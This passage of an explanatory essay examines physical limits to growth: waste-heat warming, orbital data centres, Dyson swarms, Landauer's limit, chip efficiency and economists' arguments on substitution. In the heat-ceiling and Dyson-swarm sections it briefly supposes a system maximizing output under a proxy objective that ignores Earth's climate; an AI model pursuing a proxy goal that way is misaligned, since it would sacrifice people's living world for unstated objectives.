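The temperatures in the table are probably too low, so the thresholds would arrive sooner. Balbi and Lingam leave out changes in the atmosphere that would add to the warming. They compare their formula with detailed climate simulations for the continental United States and western Europe in 2100. With 1.2 W/m² of human heat, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming and the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 K. In Budyko's 1969 model, a 1% change in sunlight changes the average temperature by 1.5 °C even if ice cover stays the same, which is about twice as much warming per watt as in Balbi and Lingam's formula (arithmetic). A doubled response would bring the lower thresholds forward by about 30 years at 2.3% growth (arithmetic).

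### Waste heat and greenhouse warming today

Waste heat currently contributes very little to climate change. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 W/m² averaged over Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 W/m² of *forcing* from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Forcing is the change in the planet's energy balance before the temperature adjusts. According to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), human activities had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C as of 2025. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, waste heat accounts for about a hundredth of a degree (arithmetic).

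Murphy's comparison makes waste heat look more important than it is. He puts waste heat at about 0.1 W/m², a tenth of the current energy imbalance due to climate change, which he puts at about 1 W/m². But his waste heat figure is an average over Earth's disc, while climate scientists normally average the imbalance over Earth's whole surface, which is four times as large. On that basis, his waste heat figure would be about 0.03 W/m². The imbalance is also smaller than the forcing, since it counts only the heat still accumulating after Earth has warmed enough to radiate some of the excess. It has more than doubled since the period from 1976 to 1995, according to the preprint of the 2026 climate study (Forster 2026).

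One watt per square metre of waste heat would be enough to matter for climate policy. Over Earth's 510 million square kilometres, it amounts to 510 TW, about 27 times present energy use (arithmetic). It would add more than a third to today's greenhouse forcing for as long as people kept using that much energy. Unlike greenhouse warming, it would not depend on carbon emissions, so switching from coal to fusion would not remove it. Balbi and Lingam note that waste heat already contributes noticeably to warming in large, dense cities.

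### A ceiling that depends on what people will tolerate

Heat is a less definite limit than sunlight because Earth radiates more as it warms. The amount of energy people can use therefore depends on how much warming they accept. Limiting warming from waste heat to 0.3 K caps energy use at 510 TW, while allowing 6 K raises the cap to about 10,000 TW.

If a system maximized output under a proxy objective that omitted the climate, physics would not stop it from exceeding 10,000 TW. Energy use could keep growing while the living world collapsed, until the damage reduced output. The system would be giving up a cool planet, an omitted attribute, to relax its budget, so growth could harm such an attribute without reaching any final limit.

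Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, treat the heat limit as a fixed threshold beyond which the planet's ecology collapses irreversibly. They compare four futures: growth without AI that crosses the threshold, AI-driven growth that stays just below it, and two paths that hold energy use near or under its present level. Their essay is conceptual and doesn't quantify the threshold, so it cannot estimate when any of the paths would reach it. They also claim that Earth is already shedding heat at close to its maximum rate, but under the Stefan–Boltzmann law there is no maximum, because a planet radiates more as it gets hotter. Their warning that ecosystems may fail abruptly does not depend on that claim, and the modelling behind the 6 K threshold gives the warning some support.

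People could also release more heat without raising Earth's temperature by letting in less sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, shades in space and even moving Earth to a wider orbit. They acknowledge that such projects raise engineering, political and ethical problems, and less sunlight would also mean less solar power. As an upper bound, if people blocked all sunlight and left the greenhouse effect unchanged, Earth could stay at its present temperature with 240 W/m² of human heat, or about 122,000 TW. Plants would then have no sunlight to live on. At 2.3% growth, energy use would reach that level in about 380 years (arithmetic). This limit assumes that the heat spreads through the air, land and water before it leaves. Very hot radiators could send heat into space from a smaller area, but building them on such a scale would be an enormous project.

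### Which energy sources add heat

Energy use warms the planet directly when the energy would not otherwise have become heat at Earth's surface. Fossil fuels and nuclear power do this because they release energy that would have stayed stored in the fuel. Fossil fuels also add carbon dioxide, and they supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. Power beamed down from space adds heat too, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed Earth. Wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no direct heat, according to Balbi and Lingam, though they can affect the climate in other ways. Balbi and Lingam leave open whether such sources could supply a civilization that kept growing.

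Ground-based solar power is harder to classify. Zhu and Zhu call it thermodynamically safe because it only redirects heat that was already arriving. But solar panels are often darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb light that Earth would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam express the extra heat *Q* as

*Q* = *P* × (*A* − *A*ₛ) / (1 − *A*ₛ),

where *P* is the power that the panels collect, *A* is the planet's reflectivity and *A*ₛ is the panels'. If the planet reflects 30% and the panels reflect nothing, the extra heat is 30% of the power collected. If both reflect the same share, there is none.

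This is a lower bound, because it assumes that panels convert everything they absorb into useful power. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 30 of them. Panels that reflect only 10 would absorb 20 more units than the ground. If they turn 20 units into electricity, they add one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear plant that converts a third of its heat into electricity adds three. Solar panels still add less heat than the nuclear plant, but the difference is smaller than the formula suggests. Panels also add less heat on ground that is already dark, and Balbi and Lingam cite studies that find local cooling as well as local warming.

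At a very large scale, this difference raises the limit modestly. If people accepted 6 K of warming, perfectly efficient black panels could supply about 35,000 TW, compared with 10,000 TW from fusion. Growth of 2.3% a year would use up the extra capacity in about 52 years (arithmetic). If such panels covered the entire planet, Earth would warm by about 27 K (arithmetic). A solar-powered civilization would therefore pass the thresholds for biodiversity collapse and severe heat stress before it reached Murphy's 173,000 TW.

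### Moving industry and computing into orbit

All these heat limits apply to Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam point out that a civilization could partly avoid them by generating energy and releasing heat in space or on uninhabited worlds. Computing looks like a good candidate for the move because its product is information, which people can send back to Earth with very little energy, unlike a physical product such as steel.

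Companies have begun to plan for this. Nachtrieb and Smith write that SpaceX has applied for regulatory approval to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and that the application cites a transition towards a Kardashev Type II civilization, one that uses all the power of its star. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that could profit from moving data centres into space. Global waste heat is not a strong reason to move them now. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and that figure seems to include all data centres, not just those running AI.

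A vacuum is a very good insulator, although Nachtrieb and Smith describe cooling in the vacuum of space as free. A data centre on the ground passes its heat to air or water, but one in orbit can only radiate it away, by the same law that governs how the Earth loses heat. Zhu and Zhu expect orbital clusters that use gigawatts of power to need radiators spanning several square kilometres.

A simple calculation supports them. At 300 K (27 °C), an ideal radiator emits about 460 W/m² from each face. To shed one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, a flat panel radiating from both faces into dark space would need an area of about 1.1 square kilometres. At 350 K it would need about half that. The solar panels to supply the gigawatt would cover about 3.7 square kilometres if they converted 20% of the sunlight (illustration), so radiators would be a large part of the structure, though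 probably not the largest. Shedding 510 TW this way at 300 K would take about 560,000 square kilometres of radiator, about the area of mainland France (arithmetic).

Some heat would still reach Earth. Radiators in low orbit would warm the planet slightly unless operators turned them edge-on to it. Rocket launches also release heat, and Zhu and Zhu argue that an orbital data centre has to run long enough to keep more heat off Earth than its launch produced. They do not calculate how long that would take. If, for example, a launch burned fuel worth 500 megajoules for each kilogram it delivered, and each kilogram of the data centre used 100 watts, the data centre would offset the heat of its launch in about 58 days. Counting the energy needed to build the rocket and make the fuel would lengthen this, but hardware that worked for several years would probably still keep much more heat off Earth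 than its launch added.

Moving activity into space enlarges the total energy budget but not the amount of heat Earth can tolerate, so an economy could keep growing for centuries while the energy available on the ground stayed fixed. Omitted attributes that depend on life on Earth, such as quiet, clean air or a stable climate, could therefore come under pressure from a fixed limit long before the economy as a whole stopped growing. But they could recover if polluting industries left Earth.

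### The Sun's whole output

The next limit is the total power of the Sun, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which works out to about 20 trillion times present energy use. Capturing it would require something like a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. Nachtrieb and Smith explain that a solid shell would be unstable and mechanically impossible, so most designs use separate satellites that beam power to wherever people need it.

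Waste heat would affect where a swarm's collectors could go, but it would not lower this ceiling, because a swarm has far more area to radiate from than a planet does. A complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating only from its outer side, would settle at about 394 K (121 °C). At twice that distance it would settle at about 279 K (illustration), but it would have to cover four times the area.

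Earth would be difficult to protect. It intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, by Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, so leaving a gap for its sunlight would lose the swarm almost no energy. But a swarm inside Earth's orbit would still have to radiate all the energy it captured, as infrared. If it radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from the swarm as it does from the Sun, on top of the sunlight through the gap. Even if Earth reflected the same share of the infrared as it does of sunlight, it would warm by about 54 K, past the moist greenhouse threshold (illustration). The builders could avoid this by aiming their radiators away from Earth, or by placing the swarm beyond Earth's orbit and radiating only outwards. Both would constrain the design to protect Earth, and a system whose proxy objective omitted Earth's climate would gain nothing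 by accepting the constraint.

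## How far efficiency can stretch a fixed supply of energy

An economy with a fixed energy supply could still grow by getting more useful work out of each joule. If efficiency improves by a factor *M*, the economy can do *M* times as much useful work, which extends growth by the time the economy takes to grow *M*-fold. A tenfold gain in efficiency would add about 100 years of growth at 2.3% a year, or about 9 years at 30% a year.

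The gains still available differ enormously from one task to another.

| Task (arithmetic) | Largest remaining gain | Extra years at 2.3% | Extra years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1.25 times | 10 | 0.9 |
| Making iron and aluminium from ore | about 2 times | 30 | 2.6 |
| White LED lighting | about 3 times | 48 | 4.2 |
| Arithmetic on conventional chips | about 200 times | 230 | 20 |
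| Arithmetic near Landauer's limit | about 3 million times | 660 | 57 |

These figures assume that efficiency improves as fast as the economy would otherwise grow. If it improves by only 1% a year, the useful work from a fixed supply also grows by 1% a year, however far efficiency is from its physical limit.

### Lighting, motors and metals

According to Murphy, electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and LEDs, which are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, can improve only threefold before reaching the theoretical maximum for white light. He expects much less than a tenfold gain in most uses. Once energy use levels off, he expects efficiency to improve by less than 1% a year, and more slowly over time.

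Chemistry sets a minimum on the energy needed to extract a metal from its ore. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron. For aluminium the minimum is about 29 megajoules per kilogram, calculated from standard thermochemical data. The best plants use roughly twice the minimum, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more heat-recovery equipment, which takes energy to build. Copper has more room for improvement, because producing a tonne of metal can require crushing some 200 tonnes of rock, which uses far more energy than the chemistry does.

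Each of these minimums applies to a specific task, and people can sometimes change the task. Recycled aluminium doesn't have to be separated from oxygen again, and a lighter car needs less metal. Motors and lamps may also be unusually close to their limits. In the online exchange *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, a critic called Murphy's examples cherry-picked, and the participant who had quoted them agreed that they do not represent all technologies. Computing is the clearest example of a technology that is further from its limits.

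### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found the minimum energy needed to erase information. Before erasure, a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1. Afterwards it holds 0, whatever it held before. Its entropy, a logarithmic count of the states it could be in, has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain entropy *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*, so

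*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, this limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, or 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Seth Lloyd explains the reason for the limit in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The underlying laws of physics never merge two different states into one, so the information in the erased bit must end up somewhere else. If it ends up in the random motion of molecules, it has become heat.

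Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Erasing a bit at 3 K releases a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K, but an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into a room at 300 K, so the total is the same. Cold helps only when the surroundings are cold too, which is one argument for saving energy until the universe is colder.

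### How far current chips are from the limit

NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip when it was new, performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). That works out to about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 250 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit.

This ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because an arithmetic operation is not a single bit erasure. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, lists both in one table and warns that the comparison is only qualitative. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts one to the other. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one must discard about 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The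 limit is then about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with roughly 10¹³ today, which leaves room for a gain of about 3 million times. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note, and actual circuits discard many more than 10 bits per operation.

Reliability also raises the minimum, because thermal noise would cause errors in a switch that used only *kT* ln 2. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable digital logic at about 100 *kT* per switching event, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could use less energy per event.

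| Energy per event, from Mamaluy and colleagues | Joules |
|---|---|
| Practical minimum for one reliable switch | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One switch of a state-of-the-art transistor | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| One digital multiply-and-add, logic only | 10⁻¹³ to 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| One operation, counting the whole system | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ |

The best transistors use only about a hundred times the practical minimum energy per switching event. Most of the remaining energy use arises because one multiply-and-add takes thousands of switching events, and because moving data between memory and processor uses more energy than the arithmetic.

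### The room left in conventional chips

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most careful estimate of how much more efficient chips can become. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. The estimate adds the energy needed to switch the transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. Leakage current turned out to be negligible.

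For the transistors, they multiplied the energy of one switch by the number of switches in a 4-bit operation. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs around 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch each time, so they set the minimum at 30 switches and the maximum at 3,000 to allow for control circuitry. For the wires, they multiplied capacitance per metre, wire length, number of wires and the square of the voltage. They then repeated the calculations many times, each time drawing a random value for each quantity from a plausible range.

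Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold (207 divided or multiplied by five). They also misstate Landauer's limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is *kT* without the ln 2, but this error is tiny compared with the ranges they use.

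Epoch AI finds that the efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year. At that rate, a 207-fold gain would take 16 years, so conventional chips would reach their limit around 2039, counting from 2023. The date would be about 2034 if the possible gain is only 40-fold, and about 2044 if it is 1,000-fold. Until then, computing could grow by 40% a year without using more electricity. It has grown faster, however, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025.

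Later work has not overturned the 2023 estimate, but it has focused more on parts of the system other than the transistor. Sharma finds no clear rise in peak operations per joule between NVIDIA's Blackwell chips of 2024 and its Rubin chips of 2026, because the newer chips also draw more power. NVIDIA claims ten times more throughput per megawatt for its Rubin system, though only on one benchmark. The two findings are compatible because faster memory reduces the time and energy a chip spends waiting for data, so the chip can do more useful work per joule even if its peak operations per joule don't rise.

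Mamaluy and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy roadmap with targets of a 100-fold gain in efficiency in 10 years and a 1,000-fold gain in 20. The 20-year target works out to 41% a year, which would continue the historical trend. They argue that better digital switches alone cannot deliver the gains they seek. One alternative is an analog circuit that replaces thousands of switching events with a few transfers of charge, but its transistors would need a different design. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 207-fold limit excludes analog circuits, which could exceed it if they worked at scale.

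### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses some because it outputs 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so a 0 could have come from any of the three. A Toffoli gate avoids this. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two inputs through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, which are still available as the other two outputs.

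As Lloyd recounts, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers can carry out any computation with reversible operations like this one. The gates leave intermediate results in memory, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that Landauer's principle requires. So the computer copies out the answer and then runs the computation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state. In principle, each step draws its energy from a store such as a battery and returns it afterwards.

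In adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower their voltages gradually to recover energy, the energy used per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed, according to *RENESIS* (2026). An operation that uses a tenth of the energy therefore takes about ten times as long, and maintaining the same output takes ten times as much hardware. This could still be worthwhile with a fixed energy supply, but the limit would shift from energy towards the materials and factories that make chips.

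Memory is also a constraint. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, point out that when it is limited, reversible cleanup takes more steps, and each step loses some energy if it must finish in a finite time. For a simple chain of calculations, they prove that repeating a reversible block followed by one erasure is asymptotically optimal, so the best design still erases some bits. In the circuits considered in *RENESIS*, an irreversible step wastes the full switching energy, far more than Landauer's minimum.

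No design can entirely eliminate the energy needed to correct errors. According to Lloyd, a computer that makes ε errors per second must release at least ε*kT* ln 2 joules of heat per second to correct them. For illustration, if one operation in a million goes wrong and correcting each error erases one bit, the minimum is a millionth of the Landauer limit per operation. The limit of 3 million in the first table is therefore not final, but nobody has shown that large reversible computers are practical. Small devices exist. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting 8-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 *kT* per junction. The adder's *T* is only a few kelvins, so refrigeration adds a great deal to the total energy use.

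### Lloyd's bound on speed

Even a computer that wasted no energy could not run infinitely fast. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest state needs a time of at least πħ/2*E* to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Lloyd treats each logical operation as one such change, so a computer can perform at most

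2*E*/πħ operations per second.

Here *E* is the energy in the computer's working parts, which can remain there from one operation to the next. The bound therefore limits operations per second, whereas Landauer's limit applies to the energy a computer uses up. The bound works out to 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd's estimate for a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit per atomic nucleus, is about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

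Heat would stop a computer long before it reached the larger figure. Lloyd imagines the one-kilogram computer filling a litre and radiating its errors away as heat. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, it would have to shed about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He concludes that the computer would have to run more slowly.

The bound also depends on an assumption that can fail. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum systems that carry out any number of logical steps while passing through only a few distinguishable states, so their speed can be arbitrarily high for a given energy. Jordan argues that a real speed limit also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. Physicists still use Lloyd's formula, as in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum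 computers* (2025), but it is not a proven maximum for every computer. For an economy with a fixed energy supply, the energy needed to erase information and deal with errors matters well before this bound does.

### How much growth the gains would support

More efficient computing cannot extend growth by much while computing uses little of the energy supply. Sharma estimates that data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024. If they had used none, the energy saved would have supported less than six weeks of growth at 2.3% a year.

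Even in an economy that ran mostly on computers, the tasks with the least room for efficiency gains could limit growth. Suppose, for illustration, that half the energy goes to material tasks whose efficiency can at most double, and the other half to computing, whose efficiency can improve a millionfold. If the two have to grow together, computing eventually needs almost no energy, which leaves the material tasks with almost twice as much as before. Since their efficiency also doubles, output can grow about fourfold, which takes 61 years at 2.3% a year or about 5 years at 30%. If computing can grow without the rest, it can continue for about 600 years at 2.3%, but food, metal and heating stop growing much earlier.

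Software could stretch the energy supply further by reducing the number of operations a task needs. Forethought estimates that better software could cut the operations needed for training AI models by a factor of about 10¹². It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and assumed 10²⁹ for training GPT-6, then a future model, so learning as efficiently as a human would cut operations by a factor of 10⁵. Forethought adds another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for better training data and for algorithms that improve on the brain's. By simple arithmetic, a factor of 10¹² would sustain 2.3% annual growth for 1,200 years, longer than any of the hardware gains in the table. But the estimate covers only training, and it rests on a judgement about how far brains are from the best possible learner.

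In *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the gap between current energy use and Landauer's minimum depends on the unit of computation. Current chips use 10³ to 10⁶ times the minimum for each switching operation. For each token, a short piece of text that an AI model produces, the paper puts the gap at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. The per-token gap is larger because generating a token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, while the minimum used in the comparison covers erasing only about 6 to 60 bits for the whole token (arithmetic). Nobody knows how many of those operations are necessary.

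The same paper reports that cheaper tokens have increased total energy use, because demand rose faster than the energy per token fell. If the energy supply were fixed, total use could not rise, but demand for computing could still use up all the energy that efficiency saved, leaving nothing extra for omitted attributes.

A given physical task, such as separating a kilogram of iron from its ore or reliably erasing a bit at room temperature, requires a minimum amount of energy, so efficiency alone cannot support endless growth in the number of such tasks. There is no comparable minimum for the energy needed to produce a dollar of value. Two programs can use the same number of operations, one to find a new medicine and the other to draw one frame of a film, and physics does not determine what people would pay for either result. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures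 information processed per joule, but this is not a universal score for intelligence, because the result depends on where one draws the boundary of the system and which uses of energy one counts.

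## Whether economic value can keep growing on fixed resources

An economy might keep growing after its energy supply levels off, because producing a dollar of value requires no minimum amount of energy. Economists use the term *decoupling* for growth in economic value without matching growth in energy or material use. Decoupling is relative if resource use grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if resource use stays level or falls while the economy grows. Once resource use can no longer rise, only absolute decoupling would allow growth to continue.

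So far the world economy has achieved only relative decoupling from energy. If the energy used per dollar kept falling at Murphy's estimate of 1.1% a year while the energy supply stayed fixed, output would take about 210 years to grow tenfold (arithmetic). Murphy suspects that part of this decline is illusory, because countries can appear to save energy by importing goods made elsewhere. A study he cites found that this explained much of Switzerland's apparent progress. A 2020 review by Haberl and colleagues found that relative decoupling was common and lasting absolute decoupling was rare, though some industrialized countries had recently grown while their carbon emissions fell. None of this evidence comes from an economy that had to grow for centuries on a fixed energy supply, so the debate relies mostly on theory.

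### Murphy's price argument

Murphy thinks growth would stop soon after energy and material use did. His 2022 argument runs as follows:

1. Energy and material use reach a ceiling and stay there.
2. At that point, half of economic activity depends on physical resources. The other half, such as counselling, art dealing and gambling, uses hardly any.
3. The economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century.
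4. Because physical activity is fixed, it falls from 50% of the economy to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200.
5. People therefore spend a tiny fraction of their income on food, energy and materials, which become almost free.
6. But nobody can live without these things, so their price cannot fall that far. If it did, one person could afford to buy the whole supply and then raise the price.
7. The physical share of the economy must therefore stop shrinking, and growth must stop with it.

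How much growth this allows depends on how far the physical share can fall. If it stopped at 25%, Murphy's arbitrary example, the economy could at most double after physical growth ended, which would take about 30 years. If it could fall to 1%, the economy could grow 50-fold over about 170 years (arithmetic). Murphy expects growth to end well within a century.

In an earlier version of the argument, Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), he wrote that the end of economic growth follows less directly from physics than the end of growth in energy use, and that the subject was outside his usual comfort zone.

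### Cheap food and cornered markets

The 2011 version treats food as the clearest case. Murphy argued that if food fell to 1% of the economy, farmers would earn far less than everyone else and could not afford what others enjoyed. But farms already produce about 1% of US GDP. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American households spent about 43% of their budgets on food in 1901 and 13% a century later, and the later figure includes what they paid shops and restaurants. The number of farmers fell, so their wages did not have to collapse. If 1% of workers can grow all the food, food can make up about 1% of the economy while farmers earn as much as anyone else (illustration).

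Food is an imperfect test of Murphy's argument, though. It became cheap because farmers learned to produce much more of it with much less labour, whereas he is asking about essentials whose supply can no longer grow. The history of food shows that people can spend very little on something vital without anyone buying it all up, but it is weaker evidence of what a fixed supply of energy would cost.

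The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, answers Murphy with the example of air, which is vital, finite and free. Anyone who tried to buy all of it would drive up the price until they had to stop, and would probably lose money reselling it. He says this is why attempts to corner a market nearly always fail. The comparison somewhat favors his argument, because there is far more air than people can breathe, while at an energy ceiling every joule would have some other use, so energy would still have a price. But his point about cornering does not depend on air. A market price reflects the value of one more unit, so a buyer cannot get the entire supply at the price of the first unit.

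Even a successful monopoly would not necessarily end growth. It would transfer income to the owner, which could be a serious injustice, but output can still rise when energy is expensive.

### How well other inputs can replace a fixed resource

Economists usually study this question with a *production function*, a formula that gives output for each combination of inputs. Let *R* be the fixed supply of natural resources and *K* the produced inputs, such as machines, software and knowledge. A common formula for output *Y* is

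*Y* = [ *aR*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*K*^ρ ]^(1/ρ),

where *a* is the weight of the resource. The number ρ determines the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the resource becomes 1% more expensive relative to produced inputs, firms reduce the amount of it they use per unit of produced inputs by about σ percent.

Suppose that *a* is 0.05. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

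*Y* = 1 / (0.05/*R* + 0.95/*K*).

As *K* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and output approaches *R*/0.05, or 20*R*. Output cannot exceed this limit, however many machines and ideas people add. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *Y* = *R*^0.05 × *K*^0.95, which has no upper limit. Output also has no limit if σ is above 1, and people could then produce it without any of the resource.

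In the table, *R* stays at 1. Each percentage is the share of income that the resource's owners receive in a competitive market, where each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output.

| Produced inputs (arithmetic) | Output and resource share, σ = 0.5 | Output and resource share, σ = 1 | Output and resource share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| 10 | 6.9 (34%) | 8.9 (5%) | 9.3 (1.6%) |
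| 100 | 16.8 (84%) | 79 (5%) | 91 (0.5%) |
| 1,000 | 19.6 (98%) | 708 (5%) | 906 (0.17%) |

The table shows a gap in Murphy's argument. Physical activity does shrink to 0.5% of a growing economy if we keep valuing it at the original prices, but spending on it depends on current prices, which can rise. When σ is 1, the price of the resource rises as fast as output, so its share stays at 5% and growth never has to stop. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in *Murphy on Growth Limits* on Overcoming Bias. When the resource does limit growth, its share climbs towards 100%, so in this model very cheap essentials would be a sign that the economy could still grow a lot.

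The same gap appears in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, in which Murphy recreates a dinner conversation with an economics professor. The professor concedes that energy might never fall below 1% of GDP. Murphy concludes that the other 99% could not then grow, because any attempt to grow would raise energy prices in proportion and produce only inflation. But if energy's share stayed at 1% in a Cobb–Douglas economy and other inputs grew by 2.3% a year, real output would grow by almost 2.28% a year (arithmetic), even as energy became more expensive. The professor's concession is also weak evidence, since Murphy says he remembered his own side of the conversation better.

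Murphy's conclusion could still be right if substitution is poor. When he calls food, energy and materials non-negotiable, he is in effect claiming that σ is below 1. A σ below 1 would also make his worry about cornered markets more serious. Starting from the first row of the table, an owner who withheld half the resource would earn about 80% more if σ were 0.5, but about 3% less if σ were 1 (arithmetic).

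Several economists worked through these cases in 1974, two years after *The Limits to Growth*. Their problem was harder than that of a fixed yearly supply because their resource was a stock that could run out, such as oil. Robert Solow used a Cobb–Douglas function with a constant population and no technical progress, and found that consumption could stay level forever if capital had a larger weight in production than the resource. Joseph Stiglitz added technical progress and a growing population, and found that consumption per person could rise forever if progress was fast enough. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal let σ vary. If σ is below 1, each unit of the resource can yield only a limited amount of output, so a finite stock yields a finite total and consumption must eventually fall to zero. Solow's and Stiglitz's optimistic results therefore depend heavily on an assumption about substitution.

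Nobody has measured σ over centuries, and it need not stay constant. Some critics of the 1974 models argued from thermodynamics that σ must eventually fall below 1, since no amount of machinery can make a tonne of steel from less than a tonne of material. Dasgupta made a related argument in his 2021 review of the economics of biodiversity for the British government. If nature can supply at most *G* each year, and people turn its goods and services into output with efficiency α, then output can be at most α*G*. He argues that α has an upper limit because the economy is part of nature and will always have material needs. In the example with σ at 0.5, the limit on α is 20.

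The inequality is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether α has a limit. It almost certainly does for steel, heat or transport, but this is less clear for medicine, music or software, whose value depends on what people want.

In the optimistic cases, output has no limit if *K* can grow without limit. But machines contain matter and wear out, so a civilization at a material ceiling cannot keep adding machines. *K* would have to grow through better designs and knowledge, and it is unclear whether better designs can keep extracting more value from the same matter forever.

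### Several economies for every atom

It is hard to believe that economic value can keep growing on fixed resources, because by Karnofsky's calculation, 8,200 years of 2% growth would require several present-day economies for every atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky credits the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson had published an earlier version of the calculation in *Limits to growth* (2009). Hanson made the more extreme assumption that the economy would double every 15 years for ten thousand years, growing by a factor of 10^200. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living. Even after 3,000 years, each atom would have to support one person. *The future of growth* (2017), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes Hanson's assumptions.

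The obvious objection to physical limits on economic growth is that value can increase without using more matter. An email can replace a letter and use less matter, and a better algorithm can be worth billions while running on fewer chips than the one it replaces.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that several economies' worth of value per atom is possible in theory. A single experience that somebody valued at 10^85 dollars would be enough. But he notes that this experience would be worth 10^71 times everything the world now produces in a year, and that a risk-neutral person would gladly accept near-certain death for one chance in 10^71 of having it.

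He also tries a more generous scenario, in which the best second of your life is worth a year of world output and every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. Growth of 2% a year would reach that amount of value in 9,150 years. For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better.

If anything like this were achievable, Karnofsky thinks people would get there by discovering the basic principles of what they value and then arranging matter accordingly. He would expect value to rise rapidly towards some maximum rather than grow 2% a year for ten thousand years.

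Hanson reaches a similar conclusion, though he rejects Murphy's reasoning. He imagines a civilization that has already spent a million years searching for enjoyable virtual worlds. If its designs kept improving by 4% a year, they would become a billion times better every 529 years. People would be indifferent between keeping a current design and taking a gamble that had a one in two billion chance of giving them the design from 529 years later, and otherwise gave them a design half as good as the current one. Humans do not seem to have such preferences. Hanson expects strongly diminishing returns to everything, including better designs.

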